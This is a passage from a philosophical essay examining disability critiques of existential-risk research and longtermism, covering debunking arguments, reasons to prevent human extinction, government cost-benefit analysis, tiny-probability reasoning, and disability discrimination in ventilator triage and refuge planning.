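The third area is bioethics, especially the ethics of changing human biology. Wells-Jensen and Beard say that existential-risk researchers tend to leave such questions to others while assuming an answer close to transhumanism. They argue that disabled people would notice this assumption, because their differences would probably be the first that an enhancement programme removed. They also worry that supporters of enhancement would dismiss a disabled person's refusal as irrational and dangerous.

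Suppose a committee on engineered viruses is deciding whether to recommend a genetic change that would protect future children against many infections. A geneticist can say how well it works. A disabled member might ask what happens to families who refuse, who will pay to care for children harmed by editing mistakes, and whether better ventilation in schools would do as much good. The answers affect safety as well as justice, because a programme will protect fewer people if they distrust it. A non-disabled bioethicist could ask the same questions, but would have had less reason to think about them.

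Wells-Jensen and Beard go too far when they support this with "a near universal law" that diversity makes nature and societies more creative and resilient. Genetic variety often helps a species survive a new disease, because a germ that kills most members may spare a few. But that doesn't mean every impairment makes humanity more resilient. Vaccinating children against polio makes society less varied in one respect without making anyone less safe.

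Their simplest argument, which doesn't depend on such a law, is that the more people work on a problem, the more chances there are of solving it, and many disabled people never get the opportunity to help. They report that disabled people are two to three times as likely as others to be unemployed and earn only 2% of doctorates in science and engineering. They also cite an estimate that 90% of disabled children in low- and middle-income countries do not attend school.

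Suppose that 10% of working-age adults are disabled and that they become researchers at half the rate of other people. Ending that gap would give the world about 5% more researchers. In a field of 400 people, that would mean about 20 more if there was money to pay them, or a larger pool of applicants if there wasn't. This gain is modest and falls well short of supporting the chapter's claim that inclusion is "a necessity for the survival of the species". But 20 good researchers are worth having, and some of the changes needed to attract them are cheap. Some researchers may only need a lecture room without stairs. Others need more support, such as Hawking, who helped to set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and could keep working for decades because he had the equipment and assistance he needed.

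## If the fear is suspect, is preventing extinction still justified?

Wells-Jensen and Beard want the field to change, but they never doubt that extinction is worth preventing. Colebrook questions why people want to prevent it at all. Even if she is right, and everyone who works on existential risk does so from a buried fear of disability, human extinction might still be terrible. If so, their work to prevent it would be good even though their motive is bad.

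### Marx's skin and the flipped coin

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates it with Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease explains what he wrote about alienation. Even if it does, readers who disagree with Marx still need to find a flaw in his reasons.

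Origins do matter in some cases, though. If a woman decided whether to believe in life on Mars by flipping a coin, and she remembers doing so, she should drop the belief, because the coin had no connection with Mars. Kahane calls a process like this "off track". His more ordinary examples include vanity, self-interest and the devotion of a mother who admires whatever her son does. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is like the one about Mars:

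1. A person holds the belief because of a certain process.
2. The process has no connection with whether the belief is true.
3. Nothing else supports the belief.
4. So she is not justified in holding it.

Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, lists colour, mathematics, religion and time among the subjects where philosophers argue this way.

Premise 1 requires the process to explain the belief so fully that good reasons played no part. A story about how someone's past led them to the belief isn't enough. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, as Kahane points out, but that doesn't count against relativity. Premise 3 is needed because people who adopt a belief for a bad reason sometimes find good reasons for it later.

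Debunking a belief also proves less than people tend to assume. It doesn't show that the belief is false, so a critic who debunked the wish to prevent extinction would not have shown that extinction would be fine. Someone else could debunk indifference to extinction, perhaps by arguing that people shrug it off because they can't bear to think about it. Kahane complains that writers in parts of the humanities often propose a surprising cause for some view, treat the proposal as established, and conclude that they have discredited the view. Colebrook doesn't explicitly draw that conclusion, but a reader of her essays easily could.

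### If natural selection made us value survival

One debunking argument in ethics applies directly to the value of survival. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, observes that a creature that saw danger as a reason to go ahead would soon run off a cliff. Creatures that tried to protect themselves and their offspring left more descendants, including us. So people would tend to believe that survival is good whether or not it is. Street compares letting evolution shape our values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck.

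One reply is that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street answers that we can only assess one value by relying on others, which natural selection also influenced. She offers the whole argument conditionally because it depends on evolutionary speculation.

This looks more threatening to the belief that extinction is bad than anything in the history of eugenics. Natural selection favoured concern for oneself, one's children and one's allies, not for the species, so people who want humanity to last have presumably extended their concern from a few people to everyone. But Kahane thinks an extension inherits the faults of whatever it extends. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. If someone persuades the man that his own grass is nothing special, he could start counting all the grass in the world, but he would do better to stop.

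Critics of existential-risk research can't make much use of this argument, because it also applies to other moral beliefs. Selection influenced our beliefs that pain is bad and that people should return kindness. If that influence discredits the hope that humanity survives, it probably also discredits the belief that ableism is unjust. Kahane raises the same problem for philosophers who debunk their opponents' moral intuitions but not their own.

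Debunking arguments also assume that some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone cares about, since otherwise there would be no such truths for our beliefs to get wrong. Street concludes that no such truths exist, but not that we should give up our values. Many critical theorists also doubt that these truths exist. They can still call a fear ugly, or show that it conflicts with other things a person values, but they can't consistently object that it leads people away from an independent truth about extinction.

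### Which premise carries the weight?

An argument based on the fear of disability is narrower, so it doesn't threaten the whole of morality:

1. People believe that extinction would be very bad because they fear disability.
2. A fear of disability has no connection with whether extinction would be very bad.
3. Nothing else supports the belief.
4. So they are not justified in believing it.

Premise 2 is easy to accept. Premise 1 is doubtful, since the films and novels Colebrook discusses are weak evidence of what researchers feel, and there is some evidence that other people have a simpler motive. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. When Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber gave members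 of the public a similar comparison in 2019, most disagreed with him, apparently because they were thinking about the immediate deaths. More people agreed with Parfit when told that the survivors' descendants would build a utopia. The critics could use this result in their argument, because it matters who lives in the utopia.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 3. A hypochondriac may believe he has a tumour only because he is anxious about everything, and until he sees a doctor his belief is unjustified. If a scan then shows a tumour, his anxiety no longer counts against the belief. Similarly, even if the critics are right about why every researcher fears extinction, preventing it is still justified if there is one good reason to do so that doesn't depend on a fear of disability.

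The debunking argument is stronger against narrower beliefs. Suppose a man thinks that a healthy, contented but less intelligent humanity would be a catastrophe, and his only reason is that the idea appals him. If his horror comes from prejudice against people with intellectual disabilities, he has no support left for his belief.

### Restating the case without ability

One way to test premise 3 is to restate the case for preventing extinction without mentioning intelligence, ability, progress or potential. The usual version might be: "Humanity is the only intelligent life we know of, and it has hardly begun to fulfil its potential. Extinction would end thousands of years of progress and leave the universe with nobody able to understand it."

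After the substitution, it might read: "About eight billion people are alive. If a virus killed them all next year, nearly all would die much earlier than they otherwise would, many frightened and in pain. Nobody would be born afterwards, including many people who would have been glad to live. Nobody would sing the songs, speak the languages or look after the graves."

The second version doesn't seem weaker, and a reader who has never thought about humanity's place in the universe may find it more moving. It does lose some arguments, including that humans may be the only beings who can act on moral reasons and that our descendants might enjoy superhuman bliss. It also loses the idea of progress, but Handfield, in *A good exit*, doubts that this idea added much to the case. He argues that we value the achievements themselves, and that it would be strange to give up many of them just to make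 the period of improvement last longer.

Deleting words isn't enough, because a norm of ability could remain implicit in a phrase like "glad to live". We also need to check whether each remaining reason applies to a man with a profound intellectual disability who never plans more than a few hours ahead.

### The people who are alive

The most obvious reason to prevent extinction is that it would probably hurt and kill everyone. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist should accept only the last two.

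In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong, roughly, if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People have to base their objections on how the act affects someone, so nobody can object on behalf of civilisation. A well-known moral theory therefore already excludes the loss of "rational life" from the case against extinction, for reasons unrelated to disability. The man in our example can't state an objection, but contractualists usually allow a trustee to object for him, and the trustee would certainly object to a virus killing him.

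The trauma of extinction could be worse than that of other disasters. People in trouble often comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but Torres points out that extinction would be. Anyone who knew it was coming would also know that no one would survive to remember them.

However, these harms don't explain why extinction would be special. Torres describes one world with eleven billion people and another with ten billion, and imagines that a catastrophe kills ten billion in each. Humanity goes extinct only in the smaller world, yet the same number of people die. If only deaths and suffering matter, the two catastrophes are equally bad. Handfield adds that a reason to spare the last generation from famine isn't a reason for the species to last longer, since we would have the same reason to spare any other generation. And if everyone freely decided not to have children,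 humanity would go extinct without anyone having to die early.

### The people who would have been born

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen notes that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that others will survive them. He asks why that matters. One common answer is that a longer future would contain more good lives.

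This reason passes the check. A future person with Down syndrome counts as one person, and the earlier formula N(1 − dw) showed that even a prejudiced discount would barely reduce the value of survival. But many people doubt that failing to create someone is a loss. A couple who decide against a third child haven't wronged the child. Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, a philosopher at Princeton when he wrote on the subject, both deny that preventing the birth of people with good lives is part of what makes causing extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reject an assumption they find in both arguments, that never existing can't harm a merely possible person. (This is the same Beard who wrote the chapter on inclusion with Wells-Jensen, so a critic of how the field treats disabled people has also defended one of its main reasons for wanting humanity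 to survive.)

A philosopher could also avoid the question of harm and say that a world without those people would be worse, though not worse for them. For the sake of argument, Handfield accepts a modest version of this view, on which it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it has a good enough life, and worse if everyone's life is bad enough. He concludes that the reason to prevent extinction will eventually reverse. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf Earth, and even people who escaped to other stars would one day run out of energy. If life became wretched for everyone and could only get worse, it would be better to have no more descendants.

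Handfield doesn't say how bad a life must be to fall below his threshold. He is thinking of unbearable heat and hunger, and a disabled reader need not object to that. But if an official set the threshold by guessing what it is like to be paralysed, the ableism would return.

### Work that other people have to finish

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine living a normal life while knowing that an asteroid will destroy Earth thirty days after our death. The asteroid wouldn't shorten our own lives, yet Scheffler thinks most of us would be deeply dismayed and that much of what we do would come to seem pointless. A scientist might give up on a cancer treatment that needed another fifty years of work. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. We all know we will die and still care about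 things, but he thinks caring would be much harder if everyone were about to disappear.

Handfield turns this idea into a simple model. If there will be n generations in total, the well-being of generation i is

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n).

Here pᵢ stands for the private goods that people enjoy within their own generation, and sᵢ(n) for the shared goods they get when later generations carry on what they started. Suppose that every generation has 10 units of private goods, and that each generation with successors also gets 4 units of shared goods. The last generation has only 10. If its members have children, they get 14, but their children become the last generation and have 10. So each generation has a reason to postpone extinction, even though some generation must eventually bear the loss.

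In the model, this reason can also conflict with the interests of future people. If the planet had become so hot that the children's private goods would be −20, their parents would still gain 4 by having them. Handfield thinks such a conflict is almost certain if humanity lasts long enough. He considers Scheffler's reason the most powerful one we have for prolonging the species, but also a partial one that weighs mainly on the last few generations.

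The man who never plans past lunch has no unfinished work, so Scheffler's argument doesn't apply to him directly, but he would suffer if the people who look after him lost hope. The argument also applies to people who aren't professors. A deaf poet who writes in sign language needs people who will sign after she dies, and a campaigner who got a ramp built may have been thinking of wheelchair users who aren't born yet. The argument explains why extinction would be worse for some people than for others, without implying that anyone's life is worth less.

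Scheffler's claim is also hard to debunk because it is about what would happen to people who care about the future. If they would despair, that would be a harm whatever made them care. A critic could reply that they ought to care about different things. Perhaps some of them should, but a person who wants her language to survive isn't obviously making a mistake.

### Humanity as something to conserve

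Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to continue. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake (it has "final value"), and that the right response to such a thing includes trying to sustain it. The second reason would explain why extinction could be bad even if possible people have no claim to exist.

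A tiger conservationist wants the species to survive, but she doesn't think the world needs as many tigers as possible. To her, a three-legged tiger counts as much as any other. If we value humanity in that way, the man with the intellectual disability is as much a part of what we value as anyone else.

People usually explain why humanity is valuable by listing features such as language, reasoning, art and moral responsibility. A woman who can't speak or reason about right and wrong may then seem to belong to humanity without contributing to its value. Defenders can reply that the species has these features even if some members lack them. That reply is reasonable, but it still bases the species' value on abilities that some people lack.

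Frick's argument has another limit. A few thousand tigers would be enough to keep the species going, and perhaps a few thousand humans would too. Because the argument is about whether humanity survives, it does little to explain how much worse it would be to lose seven billion people than one billion, which depends on the deaths themselves.

### What we owe to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because it would wrong people who are already dead. Earlier generations gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

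In April 1977, disabled activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly a month to make the American government enforce a law against discrimination. Some went without carers and equipment they needed every day. They did it partly for disabled people who would come later, and their sacrifice does more good the longer people benefit from it. On Kaczmarek and Beard's view, we would let the activists down if we carelessly allowed humanity to end.

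Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. The activists won within the month, and disabled people have benefited from their victory ever since. Perhaps that is enough to honour their sacrifice, without our having descendants for another million years. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. If they don't, the unborn lose nothing when we die out, and it is harder to see what the dead lose through them.

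Another difficulty is deciding whose sacrifices count. Some eugenicists also gave their money and careers to posterity, and nobody owes it to them to complete their work. So a sacrifice creates a duty only if it served something good. With that condition, the argument passes the check about ability, since anyone can make a sacrifice or benefit from one. It is less certain than the other arguments, and probably works best as an extra reason for someone who already thinks extinction would be bad.

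### Who accepts these reasons?

Torres classifies views about extinction by distinguishing the process of dying out from the state of being extinct. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only insofar as the process is, so if nobody suffers or dies early, nothing bad has happened. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad, because of what would be missing afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

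| Reason | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Pro-extinction views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and suffering of people alive | Accept | Accept | Nearly all accept |
| Projects cut short | Accept, if living people suffer from it | Accept | Most can accept, as a harm to the living |
| Lost future lives | Reject | Many accept | Deny or think outweighed |
| Final value of humanity | Reject | Some accept | Deny or think outweighed |
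| Obligations to the dead | Reject | Some accept | Deny or think outweighed |

These views differ most on voluntary extinction. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. An equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong with it if nobody suffered, and Benatar would welcome it.

But people who disagree about that can still agree about the virus. Benatar opposes killing people to cause extinction, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmentalist group, rejects any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives. There are exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for engineered germs to kill everyone, but hardly any pro-extinctionists agree with it. Torres, one of the fiercest critics of longtermism, holds a qualified equivalence view and still favours measures to prevent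 extinction, because it would involve mass suffering and death.

This matters because the disability critique mostly targets further-loss views. A critic can reject posthuman bliss, astronomical numbers of future people and the cosmic importance of reason, and still have an overwhelming reason to stop the virus. But she gives up the claim that killing everyone is vastly worse than killing nearly everyone. People who want to prioritize preventing extinction over preventing all other disasters need that claim, so they must defend at least one of the further losses.

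### Does "humanity" bring ability back in?

Colebrook could answer that removing "intelligence" from the argument achieves nothing if intelligence is still part of what "humanity" means. The philosophical essay *‘Humanity’* gives her some support, suggesting that definitions of humanity are hard to settle partly because many include some of the reasons for valuing it, and that most people, when pressed, don't use the word to mean only the humans now alive. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. To tell whether humanity in this sense had survived, we would first have to decide what gives a being that moral status, and many people's first answer would be some kind of mental ability.

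The natural way to test this is with a purely biological definition, under which a human is any living member of *Homo sapiens* and extinction happens when the last one dies. This definition requires no particular mental ability. The man with a profound intellectual disability is human because his parents were, and a replicant is not human, however intelligent it is.

But species change, and in a million years our descendants might differ so much from us that biologists would classify them as a different species, even though the line of descent had never been broken. It would be silly to call that extinction, so the definition of humanity should include everyone descended from us by birth. Bostrom's "less brainy but more fertile species" would then count as humanity surviving, which is a practical difference the critics want.

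The critics are wrong if they claim that nobody can say who is human without a norm of ability. They have a better case if they ask why it matters that humans, defined without that norm, survive. Peter Singer and others have long argued that belonging to a species matters no more in itself than belonging to a race. Many philosophers respond by describing what humans can typically do, which brings ability back into the argument.

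There is another answer for the deaths of people alive now and the loss of future lives. Each person matters because her life can go well or badly for her, whatever her species. This still requires that she can feel something, but the man enjoying his lunch meets that condition as fully as anyone, and so does his dog. Someone who relies on this answer can't say that humans matter more than other animals because they are cleverer, and she may have to take seriously the environmentalist's argument that most animals would be better off without us. Some people who dislike ableism won't want to accept these consequences of removing ability from the argument.

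The biological definition also fits some of the reasons better than others. Scheffler's scientist needs successors who will continue her work, and Handfield admits that they wouldn't have to belong to our species, as long as their culture continued ours. If replicants finished the cancer treatment and sang the old songs, her projects would survive even though every human had died. Most people would still be horrified by the deaths.

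### What a government should pay

A government can avoid the question of who counts as human if it considers only the people who already live in its country. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis limited to these people justifies spending much more than governments do now on preventing catastrophes such as nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They object to one prominent longtermist argument because it implies that we should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices, and they think a democratic government can't base its policy on that. Standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't have this implication.

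This kind of analysis requires the number of people at risk, how much a programme lowers their chance of dying, the value in money that officials place on preventing one death, and the programme's cost. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly ten million dollars, based largely on how much extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous work. They normally use the same figure for everyone, so a disabled person's death counts as much as anyone else's.

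Suppose a country of 300 million people could spend $30 billion on a programme that lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing all of them by one in ten thousand. On average, the programme would prevent 30,000 deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, that benefit is worth $300 billion, ten times the cost. This calculation doesn't depend on future generations, humanity's potential or space settlement.

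The weak point is the estimate of one in ten thousand. Astronomers can check an estimate for asteroids, but there are no past cases against which to check an estimate for extinction by an engineered virus. For risks like this, officials depend on expert judgement, and the experts chose the subject partly because it worried them. Their motives could therefore make a practical difference. Fear may lead them to overestimate a danger, and if their opinion is the only evidence for a probability, a debunking argument against that opinion leaves the probability without support.

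An official also couldn't simply use Ord's one in six. It includes futures in which people survive, so using it to calculate deaths prevented would exaggerate the benefit. She would need a separate estimate for catastrophes that kill people, including those that leave survivors, since on this method a disaster that kills half the country is half as bad as one that kills everyone.

These objections make the result uncertain, but they don't show that it is wrong. The invented programme would break even if it lowered the risk by only one in a hundred thousand, a tenth of the original estimate. At one in a million, it would prevent 300 deaths on average, a benefit worth $3 billion, but would cost $30 billion. A government that believed the lower figure would save more lives by spending the money on something else, such as the ventilators and home care that keep many disabled people alive.

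## Does putting extinction first cost disabled people now?

Home care comes out ahead in that comparison only if the official leaves out future generations. Suppose a country can spend a sum of money on carers and equipment that would save 10,000 disabled people, or on a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. Among the eight billion people alive today, the project would prevent 80 deaths on average, so the care is far better. But on Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the project would save 100 million lives on average, 10,000 times as many as the care.

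### How small a chance would be enough?

To match 10,000 lives, the project would have to lower the risk of extinction by only 10⁴ ÷ 10¹⁶, or one in a trillion. To outweigh the lives of all 1.3 billion disabled people alive today, it would have to lower the risk by about one in eight million.

The calculation would give the same answer for any other 1.3 billion people, so it isn't biased against disabled people in particular. But someone who relies on publicly funded help to breathe or get dressed has more to lose than most when officials look for spending to cut.

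Bostrom's larger estimates make the contrast more extreme. He supposes only a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, most of them run on computers, and writes that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His numbers give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times that figure.) He offers this only as a rough guide, but he also warns against wasting scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and a longtermist could easily put a local home-care charity in that category.

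Some longtermists dislike this way of arguing. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* calls Bostrom's early framing very counterintuitive and says people have worried about it for over a decade. Still, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill write in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that if society adopted their views, much of what we now prioritise would change. Disabled people can reasonably ask whether that includes the support they receive.

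The calculation assumes that if humanity avoids this catastrophe, it will last the whole billion years. That is a weakness whatever one's attitude to disability, because the expected future is much shorter if each later century brings its own danger. The table uses Bostrom's population of a billion people, each living for a century, and leaves out the benefit to people alive now.

| Chance of extinction in each later century | Expected future lives | Value of the project |
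|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6 billion | 60 lives |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 trillion | 10,000 lives |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 trillion | 10 million lives |
| None until Earth becomes uninhabitable | 10,000 trillion | 100 million lives |

The first row uses Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe this century, which covers more than extinction. If later centuries were that dangerous, the care programme would rank far above the project. For the project to rank higher, later centuries have to be well over a hundred times safer. Many longtermists do expect the danger to pass once humanity has learned to control its new technologies. They may be right, but whether someone gets a carer next year would then depend on a forecast about the distant future.

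### Objections to acting on tiny probabilities

Even if the forecast is right, it seems odd to give up 10,000 certain rescues for a project that will almost certainly make no difference. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) calls a decision theory fanatical if it always prefers some tiny chance of a large enough benefit to a guaranteed smaller one. Barrett thinks common sense requires a more moderate theory, and he defends moderation against several recent arguments for fanaticism.

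One of those arguments proceeds in small steps. Suppose a hospital can certainly save 1,000 people, and someone offers it a 90% chance of saving 2,000 instead. Most people would take that. The next offer is an 81% chance of saving 4,000, and each later offer cuts the chance by a tenth and doubles the number saved. After 175 trades, the hospital has given up the certainty of saving 1,000 people for a one in a hundred million chance of saving an unimaginable number. If that is a bad exchange, then either at least one of the trades was bad or a series of improvements can make things worse.

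Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to weigh small chances of huge gains has an unpalatable implication. Under a reckless theory, any sure thing is worth giving up for even a tiny chance of a big enough gain. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes right to pass up an enormous potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. So anyone who ignores tiny probabilities to protect the care budget has to accept an awkward result elsewhere.

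Ignoring small probabilities might not protect the care budget. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities can still be longtermists. It may help to consider projects as a group, since a million like the one above would together lower the risk by a percentage point, which is too large to ignore. Each researcher's contribution looks negligible only because so many people share the work.

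That reply assumes that the projects lower the risk. A laboratory that studies a dangerous virus to prepare for it might let the virus escape. An official can at least count the ventilators she has bought, but nobody can distinguish a project that lowers the risk by one in a hundred million from one that raises it by the same amount. If the project raises the risk by that much, the expected loss is a hundred million lives.

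Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism conflicts with a plausible doubt about adding up people's claims. Scanlon gives the best-known example. A technician is trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Most of us think the station should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no viewer's complaint is anywhere near as serious as his.

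The same reasoning could protect a woman who will die without a ventilator. The project raises the chance that any particular future person will live by at most one in a hundred million, while the ventilator would give her perhaps forty more years. If tiny claims never add up to outweigh a serious one, her claim takes priority. But this view also makes ordinary public health measures hard to justify. A flood barrier that lowered the risk of drowning by one in 100,000 for each of ten million people would save a hundred lives on average, yet no single resident would have a strong claim to it. Disabled people need flood barriers too, so they have reason to be careful with this argument.

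### Beckstead and the blind child

Longtermism could also affect which living people get help first. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, considers the effects of curing a child's blindness. The child benefits, his school spends less on educating him, his parents have more free time, and he grows up to be a more productive worker. These changes affect other people, who affect others in turn. Beckstead calls these ripple effects. If economic gains keep compounding as they have for two centuries, the cure will mainly benefit people who aren't born yet.

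He later applies the idea to rich and poor countries. Because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, he finds it plausible that saving someone there is "substantially more important" than saving someone in a poorer country, other things being equal.

Beckstead qualifies this heavily. He uses "important" to mean only how good the consequences are for the world, and he leaves aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. He is not very confident in his main thesis, and says nobody knows how far ripple effects reach. He also thinks people may often do better by following the simpler advice to help those alive today in predictable ways. In his outline *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, he writes that significantly relaxing his main assumptions makes health in the developing world more pressing.

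Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, reports in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that Beckstead later added a note to the passage. He denies in the note that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and says that public health should generally prioritise worse-off countries. Crary objects that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning.

That reasoning seems to rank disabled people lower too. Beckstead never says that saving a sighted child is more important than saving a blind one, but it is a short inference from his own example, which assumes that a blind child will cost more to educate and produce less as an adult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every life is worth 1 in itself and a typical worker's ripple effects are worth another 10, for a total of 11. If employers hire blind people half as often, a blind man's ripple effects might be worth 5, for a total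 of 6. A man with a profound intellectual disability who never has a job would score 1. Giving every life the same worth in itself hardly affects the ranking.

Beckstead's thesis comes closest to this conclusion in a remark about hospices. As a toy example, he says hospice care has predictable short-term benefits, but its ripple effects are arguably much less significant than those of improving people's computers. Lifelong care for a man who will never work would presumably rank low for the same reason.

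Even someone who cares only about consequences has good reasons to object to the ranking. If employers won't hire blind people, the ranking makes the employers' prejudice a reason to let blind people die. It also depends on forecasts that nobody can make. Beckstead himself says that no one could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, and an economist at the time would not have ranked a carpenter's son highly. Beckstead also thinks that teaching the next generation slightly better values might do as much for the far future as reducing existential risk, and a society that lets disabled people die because they produce less is teaching its children worse values.

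### Who gets the ventilator

Hospitals have tried ranking patients by their value to society. In the early 1960s, a Seattle clinic had far too few dialysis machines for its patients with kidney failure, so a committee of local citizens chose who would be treated. They considered income, education, occupation and churchgoing. Many people were appalled when *Life* magazine described the committee. In 1972, Congress largely ended the need for such choices by making Medicare pay for dialysis.

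The problem came back with COVID-19. Alabama had a 2010 plan that said people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilators. Disability groups complained to the US health department's civil rights office. In March 2020 the office warned hospitals not to deny care on the basis of stereotypes, judgements about quality of life, or a person's relative "worth". Alabama withdrew its plan in April.

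Complaints about other states followed. Tennessee agreed that hospitals should not take away ventilators patients had brought from home, and Utah stopped using long-term life expectancy to choose between patients.

On 20 March 2020, England's national clinical guidance body advised doctors to score all adults for frailty on arrival in hospital. The scale rated people as frailer if they needed help with daily tasks, so a healthy young man with a learning disability could get the same score as someone who was dying. Campaigners threatened legal action, and within five days of issuing the advice, the body said that doctors should not use the scale for people under 65, or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism.

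Germany's Constitutional Court went further, ruling in December 2021 that the legislature had to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. Parliament then passed a law that let doctors consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. Doctors challenged the law, and in 2025 the court struck it down because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

Suppose two thirty-year-olds need the last ventilator, and each has a 60% chance of surviving with it. One is an engineer who can expect another fifty years of life, and the other has Down syndrome and can expect another thirty. They are tied under the German rule, and the hospital could draw lots. If the hospital counts years of life, the engineer gets the ventilator, and if it also counts ripple effects, the engineer's advantage is even larger. The regulators' answer doesn't remove every disadvantage, because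 some impairments lower a patient's chance of surviving the week, but it rules out what would be the most troubling part of a longtermist version.

Regulators did not have to treat usefulness as irrelevant. In 2020, Ezekiel Emanuel and other bioethicists proposed giving front-line health workers some priority because they could save other patients, not because their lives were worth more. Their ranking is much narrower than Beckstead's because it is based on a job that is needed during the emergency, and a nurse who uses a wheelchair gets the same priority as any other nurse.

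### Who gets a place in the refuge

A refuge meant to preserve the species would greatly widen that narrow exception, because everyone's usefulness might seem to matter. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that it might make sense to fill a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since they would know how to live in the world outside. He was choosing people for their skills and said nothing about excluding disabled people. But a planner who prefers people who can hunt and farm may overlook people who need help to eat.

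The calculation with 10¹⁶ lives makes this worse. Suppose a planner believes that replacing one disabled resident with a non-disabled one would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion. By this calculation, the replacement is worth 10,000 lives, so the disabled resident loses her place. No experiment could detect such a small difference. The planner may have based the estimate only on a feeling that disabled people are a burden, and multiplying it by 10¹⁶ does not make it more accurate.

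The planner would probably also be wrong about what a refuge needs. People will break bones and lose their sight inside, and a group that can't look after its disabled members won't last long. A fairer plan could reserve places for the few skills the group can't do without, such as medicine and farming, and fill the rest by lottery. It would also have to provide the carers and equipment that the winners need, such as power to charge a ventilator, because some of them couldn't use their places otherwise.

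Refuges don't always require choosing who gets in. In a 2015 article, Beckstead doubted that purpose-built refuges would add much, partly because bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples already offer some of the same protection. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, have rated island countries as refuges from an extreme pandemic, and Australia and New Zealand scored highest. An island that closes its borders protects everyone who lives there, including its disabled residents. But both countries have long refused residence to many applicants whose disabilities they expect to be expensive, so in a sense they have already been selecting who would be protected.

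### Constraints, budgets and shared benefits

Longtermists can reply that a moral theory may do more than add up value. It may also include side-constraints, which are rules against harming people even for a greater good. The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a US president who learns that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. The president could stop him by killing everyone in the country, about 80 million people. On Bostrom's figure, this would save ten billion lives in expectation. Häggström is sympathetic to Bostrom's argument in the abstract, but he concludes that there are things we must not do however much future value is at stake.

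A constraint like this would stop a planner from killing disabled people to free up supplies, but it would do much less for the woman waiting for a carer. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill apply their argument about what people ought to do to choices that involve no serious side-constraints, and they think many important spending choices are like that. A donor who pays for asteroid detection instead of home care hasn't harmed anyone in the usual sense.

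A government that withdraws care is in a different position. If a man has lived at home for ten years with a ventilator and a night carer, and the state stops paying for the carer, it seems to have done more than fail to help him. Disability activists also tend to think society owes disabled people support, because it has arranged so much of life to suit everyone else. Whether side-constraints protect disabled people therefore depends on whether cutting their support counts as harming them, and longtermists have said little about that.

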